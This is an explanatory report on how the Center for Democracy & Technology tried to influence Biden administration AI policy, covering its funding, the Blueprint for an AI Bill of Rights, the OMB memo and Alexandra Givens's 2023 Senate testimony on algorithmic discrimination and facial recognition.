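# The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Biden administration's AI policy

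## What is CDT, and which AI policies did it try to influence?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Between October 2022 and January 2025, it tried to shape the Biden administration's artificial intelligence (AI) policy, including the rules for the government's own use of AI. CDT could publish, testify, organize other groups and file comments, but officials decided whether to take its advice.

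### The organization

CDT dates from late 1994, when the commercial internet was new. Online speech was one of its first subjects, and several of its early staff were at the Supreme Court in 1997 for *Reno v. ACLU*, the case that gave speech on the internet full First Amendment protection. CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives its mission as "fighting to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age". By then it had almost 50 staff, an office in Brussels, and projects on government surveillance, consumer privacy, encryption, elections, technology in schools, workers' rights and internet standards. Its chief executive says that everyone at CDT works on AI.

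CDT calls itself nonpartisan, meaning it has no tie to a party, though it regularly supports and opposes bills. As a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, it can receive tax-deductible donations, but federal law bars it from backing candidates and limits how much it can lobby. Its 2023 donors included the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, and Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network.

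Alexandra Reeve Givens has run CDT since 2020. She began as a litigator at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, then became chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she worked on patent reform, net neutrality, online speech and mergers. She then became the founding executive director of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law & Policy. These details come from her CDT biography, *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), which is on file with a Senate committee that heard her testify.

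### Who pays for CDT

Foundations are CDT's largest source of money, and companies are the second largest. The figures below are CDT's own unaudited totals for its US operations, from its annual report and *Financials* page.

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $4.76 million | $5.83 million |
| Corporations | $2.67 million | $2.55 million |
| Events | $1.12 million | $1.07 million |
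| Individuals | $0.23 million | $0.30 million |
| Court settlement funds and other | $0.29 million | $0.78 million |
| Total | $9.06 million | $10.54 million |

Corporations supplied 29% of CDT's income in 2023 and 24% in 2024. Those shares exclude what companies pay to sponsor events, chiefly the annual gala, Tech Prom. If all event income in 2023 had come from companies, the corporate share that year would have been about 42%.

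The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* show revenue of $7.8 million for 2023 and $11.3 million for 2024, which differs from CDT's own totals. CDT's totals include donated legal work, but that came to only $164,290 in 2023 and explains little of the difference. Spending in the filings rose from $5.7 million in 2020 to $8.8 million in 2024.

In 2023 Google and Meta each gave CDT $500,000 or more. So did the Ford Foundation, the Knight Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, and Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, sat on CDT's board as treasurer. By 2024 the donors also included OpenAI, which gave $50,000 or more, and Anthropic, which gave $10,000 or more.

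Critics have objected to this money, most sharply in 2019, when Congress was debating a national privacy law. The Intercept (2019) reported that CDT had circulated a draft bill that would override state privacy laws in California and Illinois, a result the technology industry also wanted. Unlike California's law, the draft did not give consumers a right to sue. Jeff Chester, who ran the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group that takes no corporate money, called such donations "basically lobbying dollars". Brian Wesolowski, a CDT vice president, replied that the draft gave stronger privacy rights than California's law and that CDT kept "clear lines between funding and policy positions".

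Later that year, *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups* (Stoller, 2019) reported CDT's disclosure that it had received $430,000 from Google and $330,000 from Facebook in 2018, together nearly a sixth of its revenue. Stoller's larger figure of $960,000 from "the two companies" is correct only if it includes a $200,000 grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, received $32,500 from the same two companies that year. Michelle Richardson, who directed CDT's privacy work, said the money went into a general fund and had no effect on CDT's model legislation.

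Both articles predate Givens's tenure and deal with privacy law, not AI. They show that CDT depended on technology companies for a good part of its budget and agreed with them on some contested points. Neither shows that a donor changed a CDT position. But the question of donor influence also applies to AI, because several of CDT's donors build and sell the systems that CDT wanted the government to restrain.

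Givens discussed corporate donations to CDT in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Hurt Your Cause* (2023). She said companies give without restrictions and know that CDT will "disagree with them probably more times than we are going to agree". As an example, she said CDT had led a coalition of more than 90 groups against Apple, a longtime donor, over changes to its privacy policies. She also cited CDT's broad range of funders and internal rules that leave staff free to choose their positions. Asked about her husband's job at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Givens said that the company had not donated to CDT and that he worked on business operations, not policy. The Apple dispute is the most concrete part of her answer, though it concerns one donor and one issue.

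### CDT's work on AI

Before ChatGPT, CDT's work on AI dealt with software that makes or guides decisions about people, particularly in hiring and public benefits, and with the effect of that software on disabled people. A hiring tool might score applicants on a timed game or a recorded interview, for instance, and mark down someone whose reactions or speech differ because of a disability. A benefits program can cut a person's support without giving a reason they could contest. Givens expanded the disability work after she arrived, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that debates about technology often treated disability as "a second-order priority". She also said that the harms she worried about from AI in general were "evolutionary, not revolutionary", meaning that old kinds of discrimination were now spreading faster and were harder to see.

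On 23 October 2023 CDT announced its AI Governance Lab, a unit with more technical expertise that would press AI companies directly for better practices, help other advocacy groups with technical questions, and advise policymakers on standards. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* listed auditing, bias mitigation and safety protocols among the Lab's first subjects. Its director, Miranda Bogen, and its senior adviser, Kevin Bankston, had both worked on AI policy at Meta and had earlier careers in advocacy. Bogen told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that people can agree on high-level concepts "in theory" but that the details of implementation decide whether a rule works. The Ford, Packard and Open Society foundations helped fund the Lab. In May 2024 CDT (2024) released the Lab's first major report, 120 pages on how to measure demographic traits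 when checking AI systems for bias.

### What each policy instrument binds, and how an outsider can act on it

CDT worked on several kinds of government documents and meetings, which differ greatly in force. None was a general law on private companies' use of AI.

The document with the least legal force was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a set of principles for automated systems that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Despite its name, it is guidance that gives nobody a right to enforce in court, and an agency or company that ignored it broke no rule. An outside group can respond with a public statement that endorses the text, criticizes it or names the agencies that should act on it. If officials later depart from the principles, the group can cite the Blueprint when it criticizes them.

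The AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST framework) is voluntary too, but it is closer to a manual. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. It sorts the work into four functions:

- govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks and by what rules;
- map: work out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect;
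- measure: test and track the risks;
- manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

No regulator checks whether a company follows these steps. Outsiders can influence such a document through written comments and workshops while NIST is drafting it, and the effort is worthwhile because a voluntary standard can later become mandatory. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) reports that President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build the NIST framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then told White House officials to take steps toward making those guidelines mandatory.

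Biden gave those instructions in Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written command to the executive branch. It can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden's order assigned more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, by Harris and Jaikaran's count. To get information from private developers of the most powerful models, Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. He encouraged independent regulators to act but set them no deadlines.

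The public gets no formal chance to comment on an executive order before the president signs it, so advocates write letters and seek meetings. In July 2023, for example, Givens joined a roundtable Vice President Kamala Harris held on AI, consumer protection and civil rights.

The document with the most practical force over agencies' own use of AI was a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal budgets and management. The OMB memo set binding requirements for the agencies it covered, but it could affect private companies only indirectly, through what agencies required of their suppliers. OMB enforces such requirements inside the government, and members of the public usually cannot sue if an agency breaks them. The memo implemented two statutes, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, as well as Biden's order.

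OMB published a draft first and invited formal comments, which are written submissions to the public file. Useful comments propose wording, such as a narrower exception or a clearer definition. An agency writing a regulation generally has to answer significant comments or risk losing in court, but OMB had no comparable duty for a management memo. Readers can still compare the draft, CDT's request and the final text. Even if OMB made a change CDT requested, CDT may not have been the reason, since other groups may have asked for the same thing and officials may have already planned it.

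CDT could also try to influence Congress through Senate hearings and the AI Insight Forums. At a hearing, a committee invites witnesses, who submit written testimony and answer questions in public. Their testimony doesn't change the law, but it gives senators arguments and sometimes language for a bill, which must then pass both chambers and avoid or survive a presidential veto. The forums were nine closed, invitation-only meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hosted in autumn 2023. CDT says it testified in Congress "four times" that year, counting two hearings and two forums, although only the hearings were public.

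Advocates can send any of these bodies a coalition letter, which shows officials that a request has support beyond one organization but makes credit hard to assign. CDT led more than 50 groups in asking the Biden administration to make the government's AI safe, effective and free from discrimination. In October 2023, over 85 groups backed a letter to Congress. CDT wrote in its newsletter that month, *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), that it had "joined" them, but in its annual report the following year it wrote that the groups had "joined our call".

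### Timeline, October 2022 to January 2025

- **4 October 2022:** The White House publishes the Blueprint.
- **January 2023:** NIST publishes the NIST framework.
- **8 March 2023:** Givens testifies before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.
- **June 2023:** Givens testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on AI and human rights.
- **12 July 2023:** Givens attends Vice President Harris's roundtable on AI.
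- **23 October 2023:** CDT announces the AI Governance Lab.
- **24 October 2023:** Givens speaks at the second AI Insight Forum.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** OMB publishes its draft memo for comment.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues the final memo, M-24-10.
- **May 2024:** The AI Governance Lab releases its first major report.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.

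## Why did CDT support the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

CDT supported the Blueprint because the White House had adopted a civil rights approach to AI that CDT and its allies had wanted for more than a year, and because federal agencies announced their own actions alongside the Blueprint. CDT welcomed it as a first step, and by the following summer was asking the administration to turn its principles into rules.

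### What the White House published

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced the project in October 2021 (EPIC, *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document*, 2022). Three OSTP officials led the work: Sorelle Friedler, Ami Fields-Meyer, and Alondra Nelson, the deputy director for science and society. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian also helped write the 73-page text, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

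OSTP spent a year consulting people through six panel discussions with outside groups, public listening sessions, private meetings and a formal request for information, all described in its *Listening to the American People*. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) said in the essay announcing the result, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that they had heard from hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives.

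The five principles cover automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Each responds to a kind of harm or confusion that already existed:

- Safe and effective systems: nobody should have to depend on a system that is dangerous or doesn't work. A hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, performed poorly and caused "alert fatigue" with false warnings, an example reported in Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022).
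- Algorithmic discrimination protections: people should not face discrimination by algorithms. Nelson and colleagues cited Black patients who could not get a kidney transplant after an AI system assumed they were at lower risk of kidney disease.
- Data privacy: systems should have built-in protections against abusive data practices, and people should have a say in how others use their data. Employers have used software to watch workers and, in some cases, restrict their ability to organize, according to the fact sheet issued with the Blueprint, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022).
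- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it contributed to a result that affects them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons for denying credit, even when they rely on a complex "black-box" model.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix a problem. A student whom monitoring software wrongly accuses of cheating would need such a person.

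In the Blueprint's technical companion, *From Principles to Practice*, OSTP explained the problem for each principle, set out what people should expect of an automated system, and gave examples of laws, policies and practices that apply the principle. The expectations include testing before use, monitoring afterwards, and reports that regulators or auditors can check. OSTP meant them as a starting point for more detailed standards in particular sectors.

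The fact sheet listed what agencies had done or would do. In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law. The health department had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms used in clinical decisions. The housing department would issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the administration would develop new policies for buying AI. Nelson and colleagues called these commitments "only a down payment".

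### What CDT had told the White House beforehand

CDT began lobbying OSTP on this subject before the Blueprint project started. In July 2021, it and 26 other organizations signed *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy*, a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They told OSTP that its technology priorities had "lacked the necessary focus on equity", and noted that the Trump administration's AI orders and guidance were still in force. They asked OSTP to help agencies find out how technology worsened racial inequality, to put civil rights groups on its advisory bodies, and to fund research on preventing discrimination.

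CDT and seven other groups attached a more specific memo on hiring. They wrote that, as of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on any complaints about new hiring technologies. They wanted the commission to open investigations without waiting for complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know how an employer screened them. They also wanted the government to update its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which predate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

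Once OSTP began its consultation, CDT concentrated on disabled people and biometric technology, which analyzes faces, voices, movements and other bodily data. At a listening session in November 2021, CDT policy counsel Ridhi Shetty warned that exam software could penalize disabled students for the keystrokes and speech it picked up from their assistive technology (Shetty, 2021, *Comments from CDT's Ridhi Shetty to OSTP Listening Session on Biometric Technologies*).

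In written comments sent two months later, *RFI Response* (2022), CDT described how some identity checks for unemployment benefits ask applicants to nod at a camera or make "eye contact" with it, which a blind person may be unable to do without help. Some home care programs verify visits by voice or face. People who cannot speak clearly or hold still may fail the check, and the care worker can then lose pay. CDT raised similar problems with video job interviews, software that rates workers' productivity, and shoplifting detectors that treat an unusual gait as suspicious. The comments are much more specific about harms than about remedies. CDT called for policy reforms to protect disabled people's privacy, but its most specific request to OSTP was for research into how often police respond with force to behavior related to a disability.

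### What CDT praised, and what it still wanted

In a statement on the day of the launch, Givens called the Blueprint "an important step in recognizing the ways in which algorithmic systems can deepen inequality". She praised OSTP for considering the different ways discrimination can occur, challenging "inappropriate and irrelevant data uses", and giving practical examples of how companies and agencies could reduce harm. Two weeks later, OSTP (2022) included her statement in a collection of favorable reactions.

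Givens was "particularly heartened" by the agency actions, which she called "an impressive sweep of engagement" and a good foundation for later work. OSTP could only make recommendations, but the EEOC, the consumer bureau and other agencies already had laws to enforce, so their actions could reach employers and lenders without new legislation.

In its October newsletter, *Today, CDT Celebrates Global Encryption Day* (2022), CDT said it had taken part throughout the year-long process. It said the announcement "built on recommendations made by CDT and other civil society advocates" and cited CDT's research on automated test proctoring, workplace monitoring and other surveillance. The citations are good evidence that OSTP staff used CDT's work, but they don't show that CDT was the reason for any of the five principles, particularly as the newsletter named nine partner groups that had also worked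 on the consultation.

CDT also wanted further steps to follow the Blueprint. Givens thought a federal privacy law would have given it a stronger basis, according to SC Magazine's *AI Bill of Rights blueprint unveiled by Biden administration*. She wanted agencies to improve standards for AI audits and to make sure employers, landlords, schools and others understood the risks of the systems they used. She said the government could "lead by example" by changing how it bought AI and overseeing how agencies used it.

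### The main objections

Many critics pointed out that nobody had to follow the Blueprint. Khari Johnson of Wired called it "toothless against Big Tech", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022). But Johnson acknowledged that it could change how algorithms are used if it influenced what agencies bought and deployed. Givens's plan was similar. CDT therefore accepted the criticism and offered a way around it, but this would work only if the administration followed up with rules.

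Civil rights groups were more troubled by the treatment of police and national security. In the legal disclaimer to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), OSTP wrote that the document could inform national security and defense work "where feasible". In the technical companion, it said that if law enforcement or national security concerns kept reports from the public, the information should go to oversight bodies and ethics officers. ReNika Moore of the ACLU wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", since a faulty system in these fields can deprive people of their liberty. Upturn, one of CDT's partners in the consultation, worried about a "softer set of rules" for police and security agencies, as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. Albert Fox Cahn rejected the whole approach, saying "We don't need a blueprint, we need bans" in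 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Expresses Concern That White House AI Bill of Rights Normalizes AI Abuses* (2022).

In the parts of her statement that OSTP published, Givens does not mention policing, so she does not answer these critics there. But CDT had urged Congress a year earlier to impose a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, and in 2023 it opposed any exemption for law enforcement.

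In *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections* (November 2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution found that agencies had made real progress in financial services, health care and hiring, but had paid too little attention to access to education, worker surveillance and most uses of AI by police. This is a fair correction to Givens's "impressive sweep", and CDT itself had raised worker surveillance and policing with OSTP. CDT came closer to Engler's view the next year, when it credited a handful of agencies with sustained work and said that others "should do more".

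Private companies could also ignore the Blueprint. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* criticized OSTP for relying on companies to regulate themselves, when many of them profit from AI's opacity, and for creating no central body to enforce the principles. CDT's partial answer was the government's buying power. If agencies demanded better systems, their suppliers would have to improve, and other customers might benefit. This would have little effect on companies with no federal business, and for those CDT relied on existing civil rights and consumer law, and on new legislation that only Congress could pass.

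Some business groups had the opposite worry, that voluntary principles would lead to regulation. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) stressed to employers that the document was "non-binding" but noted its "eye toward future policymaking". The US Chamber of Commerce had "concerns" within days, although two software trade associations, BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association, praised the Blueprint. Resistance became clearer when binding rules were under discussion. Industry groups then said such rules would be too burdensome and would harm competition, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). CDT could not easily dismiss the worry about regulation, since it wanted binding rules. It argued instead that safeguards support innovation, because companies and governments can face lawsuits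 and losses when they use systems that are unfit for their purpose. This argument suggests that businesses would see some benefit, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit would exceed the cost of compliance.

### From principles to rules

In June 2023, CDT, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and a coalition of 60 groups asked the White House to make the Blueprint binding on the administration. Givens had already cited the Blueprint in testimony to senators. CDT repeated the request on 7 July in its response to OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which invited ideas for a national AI strategy.

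*CDT comment to OSTP on national AI strategy* (2023) is far more specific than CDT's comments of January 2022. OMB was then drafting its instructions to agencies, and CDT wanted them to include the standards from the Blueprint, the NIST framework and a recent Biden order on racial equity. Agencies would first have to ask whether AI was appropriate for a task at all. For some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, CDT wanted further policies, including "bright line bans when appropriate". This brought CDT somewhat closer to Fox Cahn's position, though it did not say which uses it would ban.

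Several of CDT's requests addressed gaps that could undermine a good rule. NASA had three AI guidance documents that each defined AI differently, and its staff reported uses according to their own understanding of the term. CDT therefore asked for one definition, broad enough to cover any automated system that might violate fundamental rights. It also wanted the agencies' AI use case inventories combined into a single machine-readable file so outside researchers could examine them.

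CDT suggested appointing an AI "czar" in the short term and, later, perhaps creating a permanent White House office modeled on the Office of the National Cyber Director, which can have up to 75 staff. It also wanted the government to help build a supply of independent auditors, but acknowledged that this would be difficult. Academics and advocacy groups may be independent but often lack the money and staff for rigorous audits, while companies and the firms they hire have better access to the systems but generally lack independence. CDT thought a meaningful audit might need both.

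On 21 July the administration said it was preparing an executive order on AI. On 3 August CDT and eight other organizations sent Biden and Harris the *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*. The signatories included the NAACP, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. CDT's Samir Jain was one of the letter's three named contacts, which suggests that CDT helped run the effort. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms*, Givens said the order was a chance to continue the administration's leadership "by making the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding policy".

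The coalition wanted the order to require agencies to:

- refuse or stop using any automated system that did not follow the Blueprint's principles and practices;
- make sure that a system protected people from discrimination before funding, buying or using it, and keep testing it afterwards;
- have independent evaluators assess a system's impact and report the results in plain language;
- design for people with disabilities and make clear who was responsible for oversight;
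- limit the data they collected to what a service needed;
- send the White House a plan within 90 days and carry it out in full within a year;
- disclose enough in their AI use case inventories for the public to judge whether they complied.

Contractors, grant recipients, and state and local police departments that bought automated systems with federal grants would also have to comply. The groups wanted no exemption for federal law enforcement or national security agencies. Moore and Upturn had criticized such an exemption in 2022.

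The coalition worked out requirements for only one of the five principles, protection from discrimination, and wrote that "similar requirements should be developed" for the other four. Someone would still have to decide, for example, when it was "appropriate" for a person to opt out of an automated system. The coalition wanted the president to first make the principles binding by order, and OMB to then issue instructions on such details.

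CDT's July comments had put more weight on OMB's guidance, though they called it "only a first step". The August letter said more firmly that OMB guidance alone would not be enough, and neither would compliance with the NIST framework. In another letter to Biden, which Axios reported on 5 September, more than 60 organizations, including CDT, wrote that they "would not consider it sufficient" for him merely to include the Blueprint in OMB's guidance.

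## What did Givens tell the Senate about AI?

In 2023 Givens told senators that AI was already harming people who applied for jobs, homes, loans and public benefits, and that Congress should require companies to test for these harms and disclose the results. She made this case at two public hearings and one closed forum. By the autumn she was also arguing that safeguards would help American innovation and that legislation should address the dangers of the most advanced models.

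### The hearing of 8 March 2023

Givens appeared before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs a week after testifying to a House committee. The other witnesses were Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, and Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND.

Republicans boycotted the hearing, so the senators most likely to oppose Givens's proposals never asked her about them. Senator Ron Johnson, standing in as the committee's senior Republican, had wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. The Democratic chairman, Gary Peters, said that witnesses had to appear in person and that he had received Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Johnson called the objections a pretext and announced that no Republicans would attend, according to the official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland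 Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The dispute had little to do with AI policy. Johnson read out passages in which Peterson warned of mass surveillance, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and machines with the power to punish people, and Givens raised all of these concerns herself three months later.

Givens used hiring to show how AI can go wrong in any decision that matters to people's lives. In her written *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she described a résumé screener that favored candidates named Jared and résumés containing the word "lacrosse". Amazon had abandoned a tool that marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges or women's sports teams. A reporter testing an automated video interview answered in German instead of English, and the software still rated her a 73% match. A psychologist working with the company explained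 that the algorithm had picked up personality traits from her voice.

She drew four lessons from these cases:

- A biased recruiter harms the applicants that recruiter sees. A biased tool can harm everyone who applies, and applicants across a whole industry if many employers buy it.
- Employers suffer too. They often have no good way to judge what a vendor is selling, and may buy a tool that doesn't work and exposes them to a lawsuit.
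- Applicants often don't know that software is assessing them, and regulators don't know either, so nobody can identify the harm.
- One company usually designs a tool and many others use it. Someone has to keep testing it wherever it is in use, but it is unclear who.

Givens developed her last point the least. She said audits had to recur because AI tools learn from use, but a vendor can also sell a model that stays fixed until the next update. Repeated testing still makes sense for a fixed model because it may work well on one employer's applicants and badly on another's. Givens did not say whether the vendor or the employer should be responsible for the results.

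### Michigan's false fraud accusations

One of Givens's examples was MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used between 2013 and 2015 to look for fraud in benefit claims. According to figures she cited, it wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent, partly because of errors in how it linked databases. Many of these people were already short of money. They lost wages and savings to the state's collection efforts, and some went bankrupt.

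In October 2022, after seven years of litigation, Michigan announced a $20 million settlement. Split among everyone MiDAS wrongly accused, that would be $500 to $1,000 each before legal fees, though the lawsuit may not have covered all of them.

The case supports her points about scale and harm to the buyer, since a single system hurt tens of thousands of people and the state paid for the damage. It is less clearly a case about AI, because bad links between databases are an ordinary software fault and could do the same damage in a program that used no machine learning. This helps explain why CDT asked the White House that summer for a broad definition of AI. Under a narrow definition, an agency could buy a system like MiDAS without having to apply the safeguards.

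Givens reported that advocates wanted a quick appeal to a human before a state could take someone's wages. Such an appeal could have prevented much of the harm in Michigan even if nobody had found the software errors. Courts in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia had already ruled that programs using algorithms to allocate home care for disabled people violated due process, because of design errors, poor explanations and a lack of human review.

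### Her requests in March

Givens wanted federal agencies to write guidance for the sectors they knew, with the EEOC advising employers, for example, and the housing department advising landlords. She thought that the NIST framework and the Blueprint were good starting points but that businesses needed more specific help. She also wanted agencies to enforce existing law. For instance, a vendor that misrepresents how well its system works may be deceiving customers illegally, and a system that disproportionately rejects a protected group may violate civil rights law.

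Givens wanted Congress to require testing and disclosure. She pointed to the Algorithmic Accountability Act and to part of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a privacy bill that a House committee had approved almost unanimously the year before. Both would require developers of high-risk systems to disclose how they designed the systems, test them, and share the analysis with an outside regulator. She called these bills "not a solve-all". One difficulty was that few good tests existed. Givens told Peters that there were many competing ways to measure safety and bias, so she also wanted NIST and the National Science Foundation to put more work into reliable methods. Without such methods, a company could comply with a testing law and still learn little about its product.

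Finally, she said OMB should move faster on its guidance to agencies on the government's own AI. Congress had told OMB in 2020 to issue the guidance, and OMB was still working on it. When Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked how well agencies were doing, Givens said there was "quite a lot of room for growth."

### Present harms and future dangers

Matheny spent most of his time on national security. He warned that AI could help people create new cyberweapons and design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He wanted the government to consider tracking the powerful computing hardware used for AI, and to invest more in defenses against biological attack.

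The difference became clearer when Peters asked all three witnesses about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities across many kinds of work. Givens declined to predict when it would arrive, but said it would raise many of the problems people already faced, "simply supercharged", so the government should deal with those first. Venkatasubramanian agreed and said the subject did not keep him up at night. Matheny said he did not know how close such systems were, but outside audits and control of the hardware supply chain would be worthwhile either way.

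Givens had a point about the government's abilities, since an agency that cannot tell whether its fraud software works is poorly prepared to supervise anything more powerful. But her answer did not address Matheny's example. Checking a hiring tool for bias would not reveal whether another model could help someone design a virus, and that danger calls for different tests and experts. The two witnesses were closer on methods, as both wanted scrutiny from outside the company and stronger standards for the AI that government buys.

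### Facial recognition and deepfakes in June

Givens testified on AI again on 13 June 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on human rights. Her March testimony had not covered policing, but this second *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) began with police use of facial recognition.

Givens described how Iran used facial recognition to identify protesters and planned to use it against women who broke the dress code, then turned to American cases. Baltimore police had scanned crowds protesting the death of Freddie Gray and arrested people with outstanding warrants for unrelated offenses. A man spent six days in a Georgia jail after a system misidentified him. Better accuracy would help prevent mistakes like the one in Georgia but would make surveillance like Baltimore's more effective, so Givens wanted limits on how the technology is used as well as on its errors.

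Givens proposed that police get a warrant to use facial recognition, use it only for serious crimes, tell people they arrest that they used it, and never arrest anyone on a match alone. She also wanted independent testing and a ban on scanning everyone who passes a camera. In British trials of such scanning, between 81% and 96% of the matches were wrong. Givens said in a footnote that CDT still thought a moratorium would protect people best while lawmakers worked out the rules.

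Givens was much more cautious about restricting deepfakes. She feared that AI would make election lies cheaper to produce and more convincing. But she opposed requiring every image to carry a record of its origin, because photographers who lacked the right tools, or who would be in danger if someone traced a picture to them, would be unable to share lawful work. She said heavy restrictions on AI-generated content would harm "free expression, creativity and innovation".

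### Do safeguards hold back innovation?

That summer Senator Chuck Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums, which he hosted with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. Givens attended the second, on innovation, on 24 October 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 21 participants, including the investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, the heads of the NAACP and several AI companies, and two people who had worked on the Blueprint, Alondra Nelson and Venkatasubramanian.

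In her written *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), Givens asked Congress to reject the idea that addressing AI's harms is "somehow counter to innovation". She argued that a small business cannot tell whether a hiring tool discriminates, and that a person using a chatbot has to take the company's word on accuracy and privacy. Common standards, she said, would let both adopt AI with more confidence, and careful companies would no longer have to compete with careless ones.

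Andreessen had published a manifesto a week earlier that took nearly the opposite view. Since AI might save lives, he wrote, a pause in its development that allowed preventable deaths would be "a form of murder", as quoted in Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). He points to a real harm that Givens's statement leaves out, because a rule that delays a useful medical system hurts the patients that system would have helped. But Givens was not proposing a pause, and requiring a vendor to test a hiring tool for discrimination does not delay a new drug.

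How far the two conflicted depends on which systems the rules would cover. In March, Givens asked for required testing in "high-risk settings". In October, she asked for audits and referred more broadly to companies "designing and deploying AI tools". Rules that broad could cover far more products and impose costs on companies whose tools pose little danger. She did not estimate those costs.

Givens had also said in her June testimony that some restrictions on AI would harm innovation, which limits the claim. Her case is stronger for rules that help buyers learn whether a product works than for rules that restrict what people can make with it.

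### Five requests to Congress

Givens asked Congress to:

- require audits or impact assessments, repeated wherever a system is in use, with enough disclosure for buyers, the public and regulators to understand its risks;
- pass baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, ideally including a comprehensive privacy law;
- write laws for particular high-risk uses, including the "biosecurity and national security risks" of emerging frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems;
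- fund and oversee responsible use of AI by the government, including systems it buys from companies;
- pay for research on how to test AI and reduce its harms.

Much of this expanded on her March requests, but she was now firmer about audits, writing that companies should not be able to "self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards". This was a sensible addition, because a company that grades itself against a loose standard has little reason to report a failure.

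The mention of biosecurity was new. In March that had been Matheny's subject, and Givens had said the government should get the fundamentals right before turning to the next generation of problems. Now she thought Congress should legislate on both. But she gave biosecurity only part of one sentence and did not say what a law on it should require. Discrimination and privacy were still her main concerns.

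They were also the main concerns of a letter that 87 public interest organizations, including CDT, had sent to congressional leaders on 17 October. The groups urged Congress to prioritize AI's existing effects on the economy and society. To be a global leader in AI, they wrote, the United States "must lead in responsible, rights-respecting innovation that directly addresses these myriad harms". Givens quoted the letter at the end of her statement, a week after Andreessen's manifesto, with many of the industry's investors and executives in the room.

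### Samir Jain on privacy and liability

CDT also took part in the sixth forum, on 8 November, where its vice president of policy, Samir Jain, spoke about privacy and liability. In his written *Statement of Samir Jain* (2023), he said Congress should stop relying on people to read privacy policies and consent to them. He said companies should collect only the data they need for the service they provide, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as genetic information and location.

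Jain explained that consent works particularly badly for AI because a system that learns only from willing people's data may be biased if members of some groups are more likely to refuse. He wanted developers to remove personal details from training data themselves, and to test whether a finished model could reveal them. For example, an attacker might work out that someone's records had helped train a model that recommends HIV treatments, and so learn that the person had HIV.

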